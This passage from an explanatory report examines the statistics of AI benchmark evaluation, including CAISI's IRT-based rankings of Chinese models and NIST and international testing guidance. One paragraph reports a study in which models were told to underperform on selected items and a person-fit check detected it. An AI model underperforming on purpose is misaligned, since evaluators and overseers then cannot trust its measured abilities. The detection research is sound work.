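where $n$ is the number of tasks and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds. The term $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models. The others are the variance from models suiting particular tasks, the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and the remaining noise. The formula shows why extra tasks help so little: they shrink every error term except $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

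They also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because there were so few scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of rankings across many kinds of agent task from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection costing around $19,000 would be about as reliable.

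Bulut's results make the scaffold look less important. A GLMM divided the variance in the abilities of coding agents into three parts:

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Particular pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs with overlapping models and scaffolds | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the effects of the model and the scaffold can barely be separated. The second row avoids this problem but uses only 10 models and 10 scaffolds, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%.

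Part of the disagreement with Hardy and colleagues may come from the range of models. The runs on SWE-bench Verified date from October 2023 to September 2026, when models improved enormously, so differences between models account for most of the variance. Among models of similar strength, the same scaffold effects would make up a larger share. Particular pairings of model and scaffold can also matter a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others.

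The token budget, a cap on how much text an agent may process, can have a similar effect. CAISI set a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-Bench Verified, giving full weight to tokens the model writes and much less to those it reads. Its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it thinks this is probably because of differences in budget, scaffold and system prompt. An agent that needs twice the budget for a task will fail on every trial, so repeating the task makes the failure look like a stable property of the model. Running some tasks with a larger budget would show how much of the score depends on the cap.

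### Errors that no interval includes

Training on the test items, known as contamination, raises a model's score and can also narrow its interval. Suppose a model would get 80% on 198 new questions but has memorized the answers to 50 of the 198 in the benchmark. It scores about 85%, and the simple-average interval shrinks from ±5.6 to ±5.0 points. The 85% correctly measures benchmark accuracy but overstates generalized accuracy, because the model has not memorized the other questions in the superpopulation.

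Private tests offer some protection against contamination, although a lower score on one does not prove that contamination occurred. In CAISI's May results, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. Contamination could explain the wider gap on PortBench. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored within 3 points of DeepSeek's model on both tests, so PortBench may instead separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply.

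Weak prompting makes a model look less able than it is. In its July tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, for the mathematics benchmarks, and reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Most of its standard errors for those benchmarks are below 1.5 points. An evaluator who had tried only the weaker prompt would have published a precise score that was several standard errors too low.

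A benchmark may also fail to measure the ability it names, which test specialists call poor construct validity. A model might score well on a "reasoning" test partly because it is familiar with the question format, and adding more questions of the same kind would not fix this. According to CAISI, many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that a score is useful only if people understand what it measures, citing a 2025 review of benchmark validity by Bean and colleagues among other sources.

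Researchers can check construct validity by seeing whether results agree with other tests of the same ability. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of overall agent ability with scores on four benchmarks that they had left out of the estimates. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of benchmark scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and Hardy and colleagues do not treat the result as proof of a single general ability.

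An average score hides faults like these, and supporters of explicit statistical models argue that fitting one exposes some of them. NIST notes that checking a GLMM's assumptions can help reveal problems in a benchmark's design. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends factor analysis of item-level results to check whether a benchmark measures one coherent capability or partly reflects formatting, the distribution of correct labels, or contamination.

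Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one such check, called person-fit. It flags a model whose pattern of right and wrong answers is improbable given its estimated ability, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on only some test items. The check detected at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. The same method might detect a model that had memorized a few very hard questions.

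Person-fit cannot detect a fault that affects every item alike. If a poor prompt lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount on every item, the GLMM estimates a lower ability and fits the answers just as well. Likewise, if all 22 models have memorized a question, the GLMM estimates that the question is easy. An evaluator has to try a second prompt or write new questions to find such faults.

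## How CAISI has used item-level models to rank AI systems

On 1 May 2026, ten weeks after NIST AI 800-3 came out, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI combined results from many benchmarks into one score and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI says item response theory inspired its method. The evaluation uses the same equation as NIST AI 800-3 but does not mention that report, so the overlap does not show that CAISI took the method from it.

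### How the aggregate score is built

CAISI used the one-parameter version of IRT, the Rasch model. It numbers models by $i$ and tasks by $j$, the reverse of the notation used here, and writes

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Swapping the subscripts, writing $b_j$ for the model's ability and replacing difficulty with easiness, $u_i=-\delta_i$, gives

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=b_j+u_i$$

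This is the equation of the simplest GLMM. CAISI does not say whether it treats the item difficulties as random draws or as unknown constants, so its analysis may not strictly be a GLMM.

The data came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, nine of which appear in the table of results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On complete data with equal weights, IRT gives the same ranking as average scores, as *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) confirmed on one dataset. IRT is more useful when results are missing, as with GPT-5.4 mini, which has no score on the abstract reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems during the test.

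CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. Without weights, the 489 problems in SWE-Bench Verified would count 16 times as much as the 30 in OTIS-AIME 2025. If the weights apply to the nine benchmarks in the table, they work out as follows:

| Domain | Benchmarks | Weight of each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% |
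| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench | 10% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience, GPQA-Diamond | 10% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024, SMT 2025 | 6.7% |

Weighting the benchmarks equally makes a single OTIS-AIME problem count about 11 times as much as a single SWE-Bench Verified problem. Equal weights are a reasonable choice for an overall score, but they make the result depend heavily on a few items, and the error calculation has to account for that. CAISI does not explain how it calculated its intervals, or how it handled PortBench's partial scores in an equation for answers that are either right or wrong.

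### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI reports abilities on a scale borrowed from Elo ratings in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one against an opponent. Here the "opponent" is a task, and 400 more points multiply a model's odds of solving it by ten. The May chart describes the same scale in steps of 200 points, each of which roughly triples the odds, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. In terms of the equation,

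$$\text{score}=c+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,b_j\approx c+174\,b_j$$

where $c$ is an arbitrary constant. Only differences between scores have a meaning, so a score of 800 is not "twice" a score of 400.

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 1260 | ± 28 |
| Anthropic Opus 4.6 | 999 | ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ± 28 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving any given task are $10^{460/400}$, or about 14, times as high. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points, or between 11 and 18 times the odds. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 ± 54 points, which is not a significant difference. CAISI calls those two scores similar.

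Fourteen times the odds does not mean 14 times as many tasks solved:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's chance on the same task | 61% | 82% | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The gaps between benchmark scores are smaller. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times as high. The gap shrinks because each score averages over tasks of varied difficulty. If difficulty within a benchmark has a standard deviation of 2 log-odds, one model can have 14 times the other's odds of success on every task and the two can still average about 69% and 31%.

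Varied difficulty explains the results on some of the other benchmarks much less convincingly. With the same spread, GPT-5.5 should score about 95% on a benchmark where DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 74%, but it scored 81% on SWE-Bench Verified and 79% on FrontierScience, a test of expert-level scientific reasoning. The one-parameter equation assumes that the better model has the same advantage everywhere, but GPT-5.5's advantage seems much larger in hacking than in science. The interval of ± 28 points does not necessarily allow for this, and the 14-fold figure is best read as an average over CAISI's selection of tasks.

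### From points to months

To turn scores into a delay, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and fitted separate straight lines to the leading US and Chinese models. It used least squares, which minimizes the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If the US line is $\alpha+rt$, where $t$ is the date and $r$ the number of points gained per month, the lag of a model that scores 800 is

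$$\text{lag}=t_{\text{release}}-\frac{800-\alpha}{r}$$

The fraction is the date when the US line reached 800. CAISI says the US frontier tends to lead the Chinese frontier by roughly eight months, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs much like GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier.

CAISI doesn't give the slope of the line or a score for GPT-5, but the pace can be roughly inferred. If GPT-5 scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 eight months later, the US frontier rose by about 58 points a month. At that pace, the ± 28 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro equal about half a month. A different choice of benchmarks that moved its score by 100 points would change the estimate by 1.7 months, far more than the published interval allows for.

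### The dispute over eight months

DeepSeek estimated a shorter lag. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it placed the model's reasoning slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and inferred a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". According to *The Gap Closes Again*, DeepSeek reported 95.2% for its model on a mathematics competition from February 2026, compared with 97.7% for GPT-5.4 and 96.2% for Opus 4.6. The gap with GPT-5.4 was wider on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of long programming tasks, where DeepSeek's model scored 67.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%.

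CAISI interprets DeepSeek's data more generously than DeepSeek did. According to CAISI, the data make the model about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, so the disagreement is between that estimate and CAISI's eight months. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes DeepSeek's figure as broadly consistent with other estimates of a seven-month US lead.

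The choice of tests is a more likely cause of the disagreement than a faulty installation. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large gap in the aggregate score to three of the nine benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A faulty installation is unlikely because CAISI ran the model on servers it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond.

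A simple calculation from CAISI's table supports them. It averages the scores within each domain and then across domains, with no IRT:

| Benchmarks included | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| Without the three disputed ones | 89% | 85% | 84% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is well behind Opus 4.6 when the three benchmarks are included but nearly level with it when they are left out, much as DeepSeek's own results suggest. The three make up a third of the benchmarks but half of the weight, because two of them are each the only benchmark listed in its domain.

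CAISI may still have been right to include the disputed tests. Nearly all the scores on the three mathematics benchmarks are above 90%, so those benchmarks barely separate the models, and a suite without the disputed tests would measure differences between frontier models poorly. Private tests also offer some protection against contamination, but outsiders cannot inspect the items or repeat the test. Only PortBench has this disadvantage in full. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and CAISI used a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks a few outside parties may have seen.

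CAISI says in the evaluation that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it looked for tests the Chinese model would fail. But a suite fixed in advance can still give too much weight to one kind of task, and it is not necessarily a representative sample of what people use AI for.

Brand and Lambert also object to the test conditions. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and a fixed token budget to make the results comparable. But developers train their models to work in fuller programming tools such as Claude Code, so Brand and Lambert want each model tested with its preferred tools and prompts, which would show what it can do at its best. Either approach could be the right choice, but the two could produce different lags. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than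 Lambert does.

Other indexes generally show a smaller or steadier gap. Brand and Lambert use the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, to put the gap at three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's chart with a fairly constant one in an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It also suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, but offers no evidence that this affected the results. Epoch AI and CAISI both use IRT, so their estimates probably differ more because of the benchmarks, weights and test conditions than because of the basic equation.

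### A cyber score estimated from part of the test

One of the disputed results is partly an estimate. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only a subset of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used IRT to fill in the rest, a procedure known as imputation. It does not give the details, but the standard approach uses other models' answers to estimate the difficulty of every item and the subset to estimate the new model's ability. If $S$ is the set of items tested, the imputed score is then

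$$\hat{A}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i\in S}\bar{x}_i+\sum_{i\notin S}\sigma(\hat{b}+\hat{u}_i)\right]$$

This corrects for a subset that is easier or harder than the full set, but the imputed results add no new evidence about the model. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is unusually good at a type of challenge that the subset left out, the imputed score will not reflect that. The score also depends on whether CAISI estimated $\hat{b}$ from hacking tasks alone or from all domains, and CAISI does not say which.

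CAISI gives no margin of error for the 32% score in either the May or the July table, and it does not give the size of the subset. If the subset contained 100 items, the standard error would be about 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for all 285 items. An error of several points would still not close the 39-point gap to GPT-5.5.

### What changed in the GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI applied the method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released about six months before it, in December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was released about four months before it, in February 2026.

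The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that Chinese developers were catching up, because CAISI had changed the benchmark suite. The suite now had nine current benchmarks and six older ones that help place earlier models on the scale. CAISI had removed ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, and with it the abstract reasoning domain. It had added ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks from known software flaws. CAISI also fitted a separate IRT model to the cyber results, which gave a measure of hacking ability apart from the combined score. The July document does not list the aggregate scores or say whether the domains still had equal weights.

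The trend lines now started with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and used only models that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lines therefore track leading models rather than typical releases. This rule also favors models that scored higher in testing by chance.

Around each line, CAISI drew a 95% Working–Hotelling band. The textbook formula for such a band is

$$\hat{y}(t)\pm\sqrt{2F}\;\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\frac{(t-\bar{t})^2}{\sum_k(t_k-\bar{t})^2}}$$

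where $m$ is the number of models on the line, $t_k$ are their release dates, $\bar{t}$ is the average date and $\hat{\sigma}$ measures the scatter of scores around the line. $F$ is the 95% point of a standard distribution with 2 and $m-2$ degrees of freedom. An ordinary interval covers the line's height at one chosen date. This band is meant to cover the whole line at once, so it has to be wider. With eight models, $\sqrt{2F}$ is 3.2, while the multiplier for a single date would be 2.4. CAISI explains that the data reject, at the 95% level, any straight line that leaves the band at any point.

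Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that eight US models came out at even intervals over 18 months, their scores rose by 58 points a month, and the scatter around the trend line was 60 points. The band would be ±68 points in the middle and ±124 points at either end, or about ±1.2 and ±2.1 months. The trend would then be too uncertain to support a lag stated to the nearest month.

The band shows uncertainty about the line, assuming that progress is linear. It does not account for the choice of benchmarks, and the next model's score can easily fall outside it.

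Later estimates for other models also vary with the method. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability for the newer GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days between the release of a frontier model and the release of an open-weight model that reached its score. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. This method doesn't require fitting a straight line, but a single early or late release can shift the result by weeks.

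### Which accuracy the margins of error describe

Unlike the May table, the July table gives a margin for almost every benchmark score. The accompanying charts label their error bars as standard errors. CAISI does not specify in either evaluation whether the percentages measure performance on the items tested or on similar items in general, although NIST had recommended in February that evaluators define their measure explicitly.

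Judging by the published numbers, CAISI probably used the standard error formula for a simple average with one trial per item. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% on the 198 items of GPQA-Diamond, so the formula gives a standard error of √(0.955 × 0.045/198), or 1.5 percentage points, which matches the table. The formula also reproduces the margins for the other four models on GPQA-Diamond and for all four fully tested models on CTF-Archive-Diamond. These margins are therefore valid for generalized accuracy, provided that the items are independent draws from a wider population.

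On the mathematics benchmarks, by contrast, CAISI appears to have calculated standard errors as if repeated answers to the same problem were independent. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025, which is impossible on 30 problems with one trial each. All five models' scores fit seven trials per problem, or 210 answers, and their standard errors fit a formula that treats those answers as independent. With four trials per problem, the same formula fits nine of the ten results on the other two mathematics benchmarks. CAISI does not state the number of trials, so this is an inference, but 14 matches out of 15 are hard to explain otherwise.

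Pooling repeated answers in this way does not give a suitable standard error for either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. On the 55 problems of PUMaC 2024, GPT-5.5 scored 96.4 ± 1.3%, with eight wrong answers out of 220. If those errors came from two problems that it failed on all four trials, the standard error for generalized accuracy would be 2.5 percentage points, nearly twice the published figure. The estimated standard error for benchmark accuracy would be zero, because no problem's result varied between trials.

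GPT-5.5's score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME is the extreme case, because the formula gives a margin of zero for any perfect score. That margin is nearly right for benchmark accuracy, since 210 right answers out of 210 give a Wilson interval of 98.2% to 100%. But the seven trials reused the same 30 problems, so they didn't test the model on any others. If GPT-5.5 could never solve 5% of problems of this kind, a random set of 30 would still have a 21% chance of containing none of them, and the model would then score 100% on every run. Its mistakes on PUMaC and SMT, which also consist of advanced high school problems, are direct evidence that it is not perfect on similar mathematics.

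The meaning of the error bars has also changed between publications. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days after the GLM-5.2 assessment, shows 95% confidence intervals on its ExploitBench chart, while the earlier chart shows standard errors. With a 95% confidence interval, GLM-5.2's score of 21.4 ± 0.9% would be about 21.4 ± 1.8%. Someone comparing the two charts by eye could think the older results are twice as precise as they are.

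In May, CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method "in the near future". According to CAISI's listing, its research blog had four posts by June, but none gave that account. The July appendix gave the rule for choosing frontier models and the type of confidence band. It left out the slopes of the trend lines and the imputation method, and it didn't explain how CAISI calculated the intervals for ability or treated partial scores. An outside statistician would need all of this to reproduce the eight-month estimate.

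## Where the report stands among official guidance on AI testing

NIST AI 800-3 is a research report with no legal force, so a company that publishes only a percentage score breaks no rule. Keller and colleagues argue that evaluations of language models become more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing the results and disclose its assumptions. They describe GLMMs as one promising approach, and NIST plans further publications on the subject. The intended readers include people who buy, test and develop AI systems.

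As of early December 2026, no law, contract rule or technical standard appears to refer to the report. It could still gain influence through later NIST guidance, technical standards or government purchasing.

### How a recommendation can become a requirement

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft on another subject, shows how NIST's work can enter the international standards process. It proposes templates for describing AI models and datasets to the public. NIST intends to revise the draft and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee and its international counterpart accept the draft, it will go through the usual negotiations among countries, with NIST as one of many participants.

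Even the finished standard would be voluntary. The word "shall" in such a document marks a requirement that an organization must meet only if it claims to conform. Any obligation to conform would have to come from outside the standard, such as from a supplier's contract.

The draft's basic template for AI models requires only information that identifies the model and makes evaluation results optional, so it would do little to improve statistical reporting. But anyone can write a "profile", a stricter version of the template for a particular use. A profile for government buyers could make the evaluation field compulsory and add entries for the number of trials, the standard error and the kind of accuracy measured. The last entry could bring AI 800-3's distinction between kinds of accuracy into a standard.

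### NIST's draft on benchmark practices

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is closer to a manual. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026, less than three weeks before AI 800-3, and took comments until 31 March. Its practices are also voluntary and, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, are mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, use or independently test AI systems.

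The draft divides evaluation into three stages. Evaluators first define their objective and select benchmarks, recording whether each one measures the ability of interest directly or by proxy. They then design the test, run it and look for faults. One important choice is whether to give the model internet access, which could let it look up the answers. Finally, they analyze and report the results.

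Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that, for the analysis, CAISI recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, adds that CAISI's draft identifies two sources of variation that add together: randomness in the model's replies and the hypothetical sampling of test items. These correspond to the terms W/(nK) and B/n in the variance formula for an average score, and only an interval for generalized accuracy needs both. Someone who follows the draft therefore still has to decide which accuracy to report, and AI 800-3 helps with that decision.

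CAISI also cautions in the draft that the analysis may not account for prompt format or task conditions. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results along with the totals. Item-level results from repeated trials would be especially useful, because outsiders could use them to estimate W and B.

NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-2. NIST's list of AI news up to late November 2026 includes no final version.

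### The case that accuracy is not enough

The Princeton researchers welcomed the draft's structure but urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective of its own. They drew on a study by Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues, who tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The study used more than 500 benchmark runs and twelve measures of reliability, in four groups:

| Group | Question |
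|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task? |
| Robustness | Does it cope with reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults? |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its success rate? |
| Safety | How often does it break set rules, and how serious is the harm? |

The researchers borrowed these groups from aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial control. They ran each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined score for the first three groups improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

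On consistency, the researchers point out that an agent with a 70% success rate on a task may fail on any given attempt. They also compare two equally accurate agents, one that always fails the same tasks and one that fails different tasks each time. Only the first agent's owner can identify the tasks it will fail and give them to someone else. The invented Models A and B differed in the same way.

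Within-question variance (W) measures only the part of consistency that concerns whether an agent gets the same outcome each time it attempts a question. W is half the average chance that two runs of a question have different outcomes. An agent can get the same outcome every time and still take different steps or spend ten times as much on some runs, and W does not measure those differences.

W also tends to fall as accuracy rises, because a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. Two invented agents show how this affects the comparison:

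| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Within-question variance, W | 0.105 | 0.063 |
| Chance that two runs of a task disagree | 21% | 13% |
| W as a share of total variance | 50% | 70% |
| Chance that a retry succeeds after a failure | 35% | 63% |

The newer agent is more consistent by the measure in the third row but less consistent by the one in the fourth, where a larger share of the variation in its results comes from chance on each run. Both descriptions are correct. Whether consistency appears to have kept pace with accuracy depends partly on whether the measure adjusts for accuracy, so evaluators should say which measure they used.

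The researchers asked NIST to add this kind of variance decomposition to AI 800-2. NIST had already demonstrated it with GLMMs in AI 800-3, published six weeks before their comment. The other groups need different data. To measure predictability, for example, an evaluator has to ask the agent how confident it is and compare the reply with the outcome. Wrong answer keys especially distort this measure, because they make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. On τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent when the researchers used only tasks they had checked.

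They accept that accuracy is necessary but object to relying on it alone, and their objection is strongest where an agent acts without supervision. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person who checks its work, but not to issue refunds by itself. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. An average score counts a refund of the wrong amount and a reply in the wrong format as one failure each, so a more precise standard error would not help a company judge this risk.

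Civil rights groups also wrote to NIST, and their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible.

### International guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The network's members are AI institutes from nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and from the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the document as a complement to AI 800-2, aimed at independent testers who use existing benchmarks.

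NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees with NIST on the basics of handling uncertainty. It recommends that evaluators report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent), run several trials per item and, where possible, calculate in advance how many items they need. But it excludes the interpretation of results from its scope and does not ask evaluators to choose between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. It repeatedly cites the AI 800-2 draft but never mentions AI 800-3.

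NAAIMES recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report results from another, because adjusting them on the reported items can inflate the score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test. Testing on fewer items makes the result less precise. If the final test uses a quarter of the earlier 200-item benchmark, or 50 items, the interval for generalized accuracy widens from ±6.0 to ±12.0 points with one trial per item. With ten trials per item, it is still ±7.5 points.

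NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. An evaluator who can find good settings with 50 items should keep the other 150 for the test, which gives an interval of ±6.9 points. Tuning on all 200 items would keep the narrower interval, but that interval would not account for the resulting bias.

### Measuring what people can do with AI

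NIST's newest draft on evaluation, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, deals with people as well as models. ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI.) The center, by then called CAISSI, requested comments on the draft on 24 November 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period runs until 22 February 2027. NAAIMES describes uplift studies as tests of whether AI helps people do tasks meaningfully better than what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search, but its own guidance does not cover these studies.

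These studies need a different error calculation because people differ from one another. In the simplest design, a researcher assigns volunteers at random to work with or without AI and compares the two success rates. If each person attempts one task, the textbook standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{m_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{m_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of people. Suppose 60% of 50 people succeed with AI and 40% of another 50 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 20 points, with a 95% interval of about ±19. Running the AI model on thousands of benchmark questions would not narrow that interval, but recruiting 200 people per group would halve it.

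AI 800-3's distinction still matters because the researcher also chooses the tasks. If everyone attempts the same laboratory procedure, adding volunteers improves the estimate of uplift on that procedure but provides no evidence about how much uplift varies across other procedures. A GLMM with random effects for both people and tasks can estimate the wider uncertainty if the study includes enough tasks.

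### Government purchasing

Better statistics could have their most direct effect in federal procurement. On 18 March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for the US government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help evaluate systems on USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI tools. The two agencies plan to develop guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring how they perform afterwards. MeriTalk reported that CAISI will also select and interpret benchmarks. NIST's announcement does not commit either agency to the methods in AI 800-3.

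A hypothetical purchasing rule shows what is at stake. Suppose an agency accepts any system that scores at least 85% on 200 items, with one trial per item, and the items are a random sample of the agency's work. The chance of a wrong decision depends on the system's generalized accuracy and the number of items:

| Generalized accuracy | Wrong decision | Chance with 200 items | Chance with 2,000 items |
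|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | Accept | 39% | 12% |
| 86% | Reject | 30% | 9% |

With 200 items, the rule is unreliable for systems close to the threshold. The agency could instead require the whole 95% interval to lie above 85%. It would then seldom accept a system that falls short, but it would reject many good ones unless the test was large. The better rule depends on how much harm each mistake does, and the agency cannot weigh those harms sensibly without a valid standard error.

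Agencies also have an advantage over the makers of public benchmarks. An agency that wants to know how well a system summarizes its case files can test it on files drawn at random from its own archive. Generalized accuracy then refers to a real population of files, at least until the agency's work changes. Repeating the test after deployment would show whether the work has changed.

### Tests on withheld data

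NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on hidden datasets, which reduces the risk of contamination, a source of error that confidence intervals don't account for. Developers submit their models voluntarily. NIST is starting with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It plans to add language tasks later, according to PYMNTS.

NIST scores all the models on the same test with the same metrics, so an analyst with item-level results could use paired differences to compare them. But hidden data can still be unrepresentative. If one laboratory supplies all the images for a task, they may all have been made with the same equipment and methods. A model's score would then be good evidence about that laboratory's images but weaker evidence about images from elsewhere. The program's three initial tasks would also be a very small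 sample for generalizing to scientific image analysis as a whole.

### A reporting checklist

A reader could draw up a checklist from the argument in NIST's summary of AI 800-3 and the standard formulas, though the summary doesn't include one. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is a useful case to try it on because the assessment gives margins of error for nearly all its benchmark scores and CAISI co-published AI 800-3.

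| What to report | In the GLM-5.2 assessment |
|---|---|
| Whether the score estimates benchmark or generalized accuracy, and for generalized accuracy, which wider set of items | Not stated |
| The number of trials per item | Not stated, though the scores fit one trial on GPQA-Diamond and seven on OTIS-AIME 2025 |
| Whether a margin is a standard error or a 95% interval, and how the evaluator calculated it | Labeled as standard errors in the charts, with no formula |
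| How the calculation treats repeated answers and related items | Not explained, though the mathematics margins fit a formula that treats repeated answers as independent |
| Prompts, tools and limits that could change the score | Partly covered, including how much scores fell without Z.ai's own mathematics prompt |
| For a claim that one model beats or matches another, an interval for the difference | Not possible for readers to calculate for the overall comparison, because CAISI lists no aggregate scores |

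The first two rows take only a few words and help readers the most. If an evaluator ran one trial on each of n independent items, readers can calculate the standard error for generalized accuracy from the score and n. With repeated trials, they also need either the item-level results or the evaluator's estimates of W and B.

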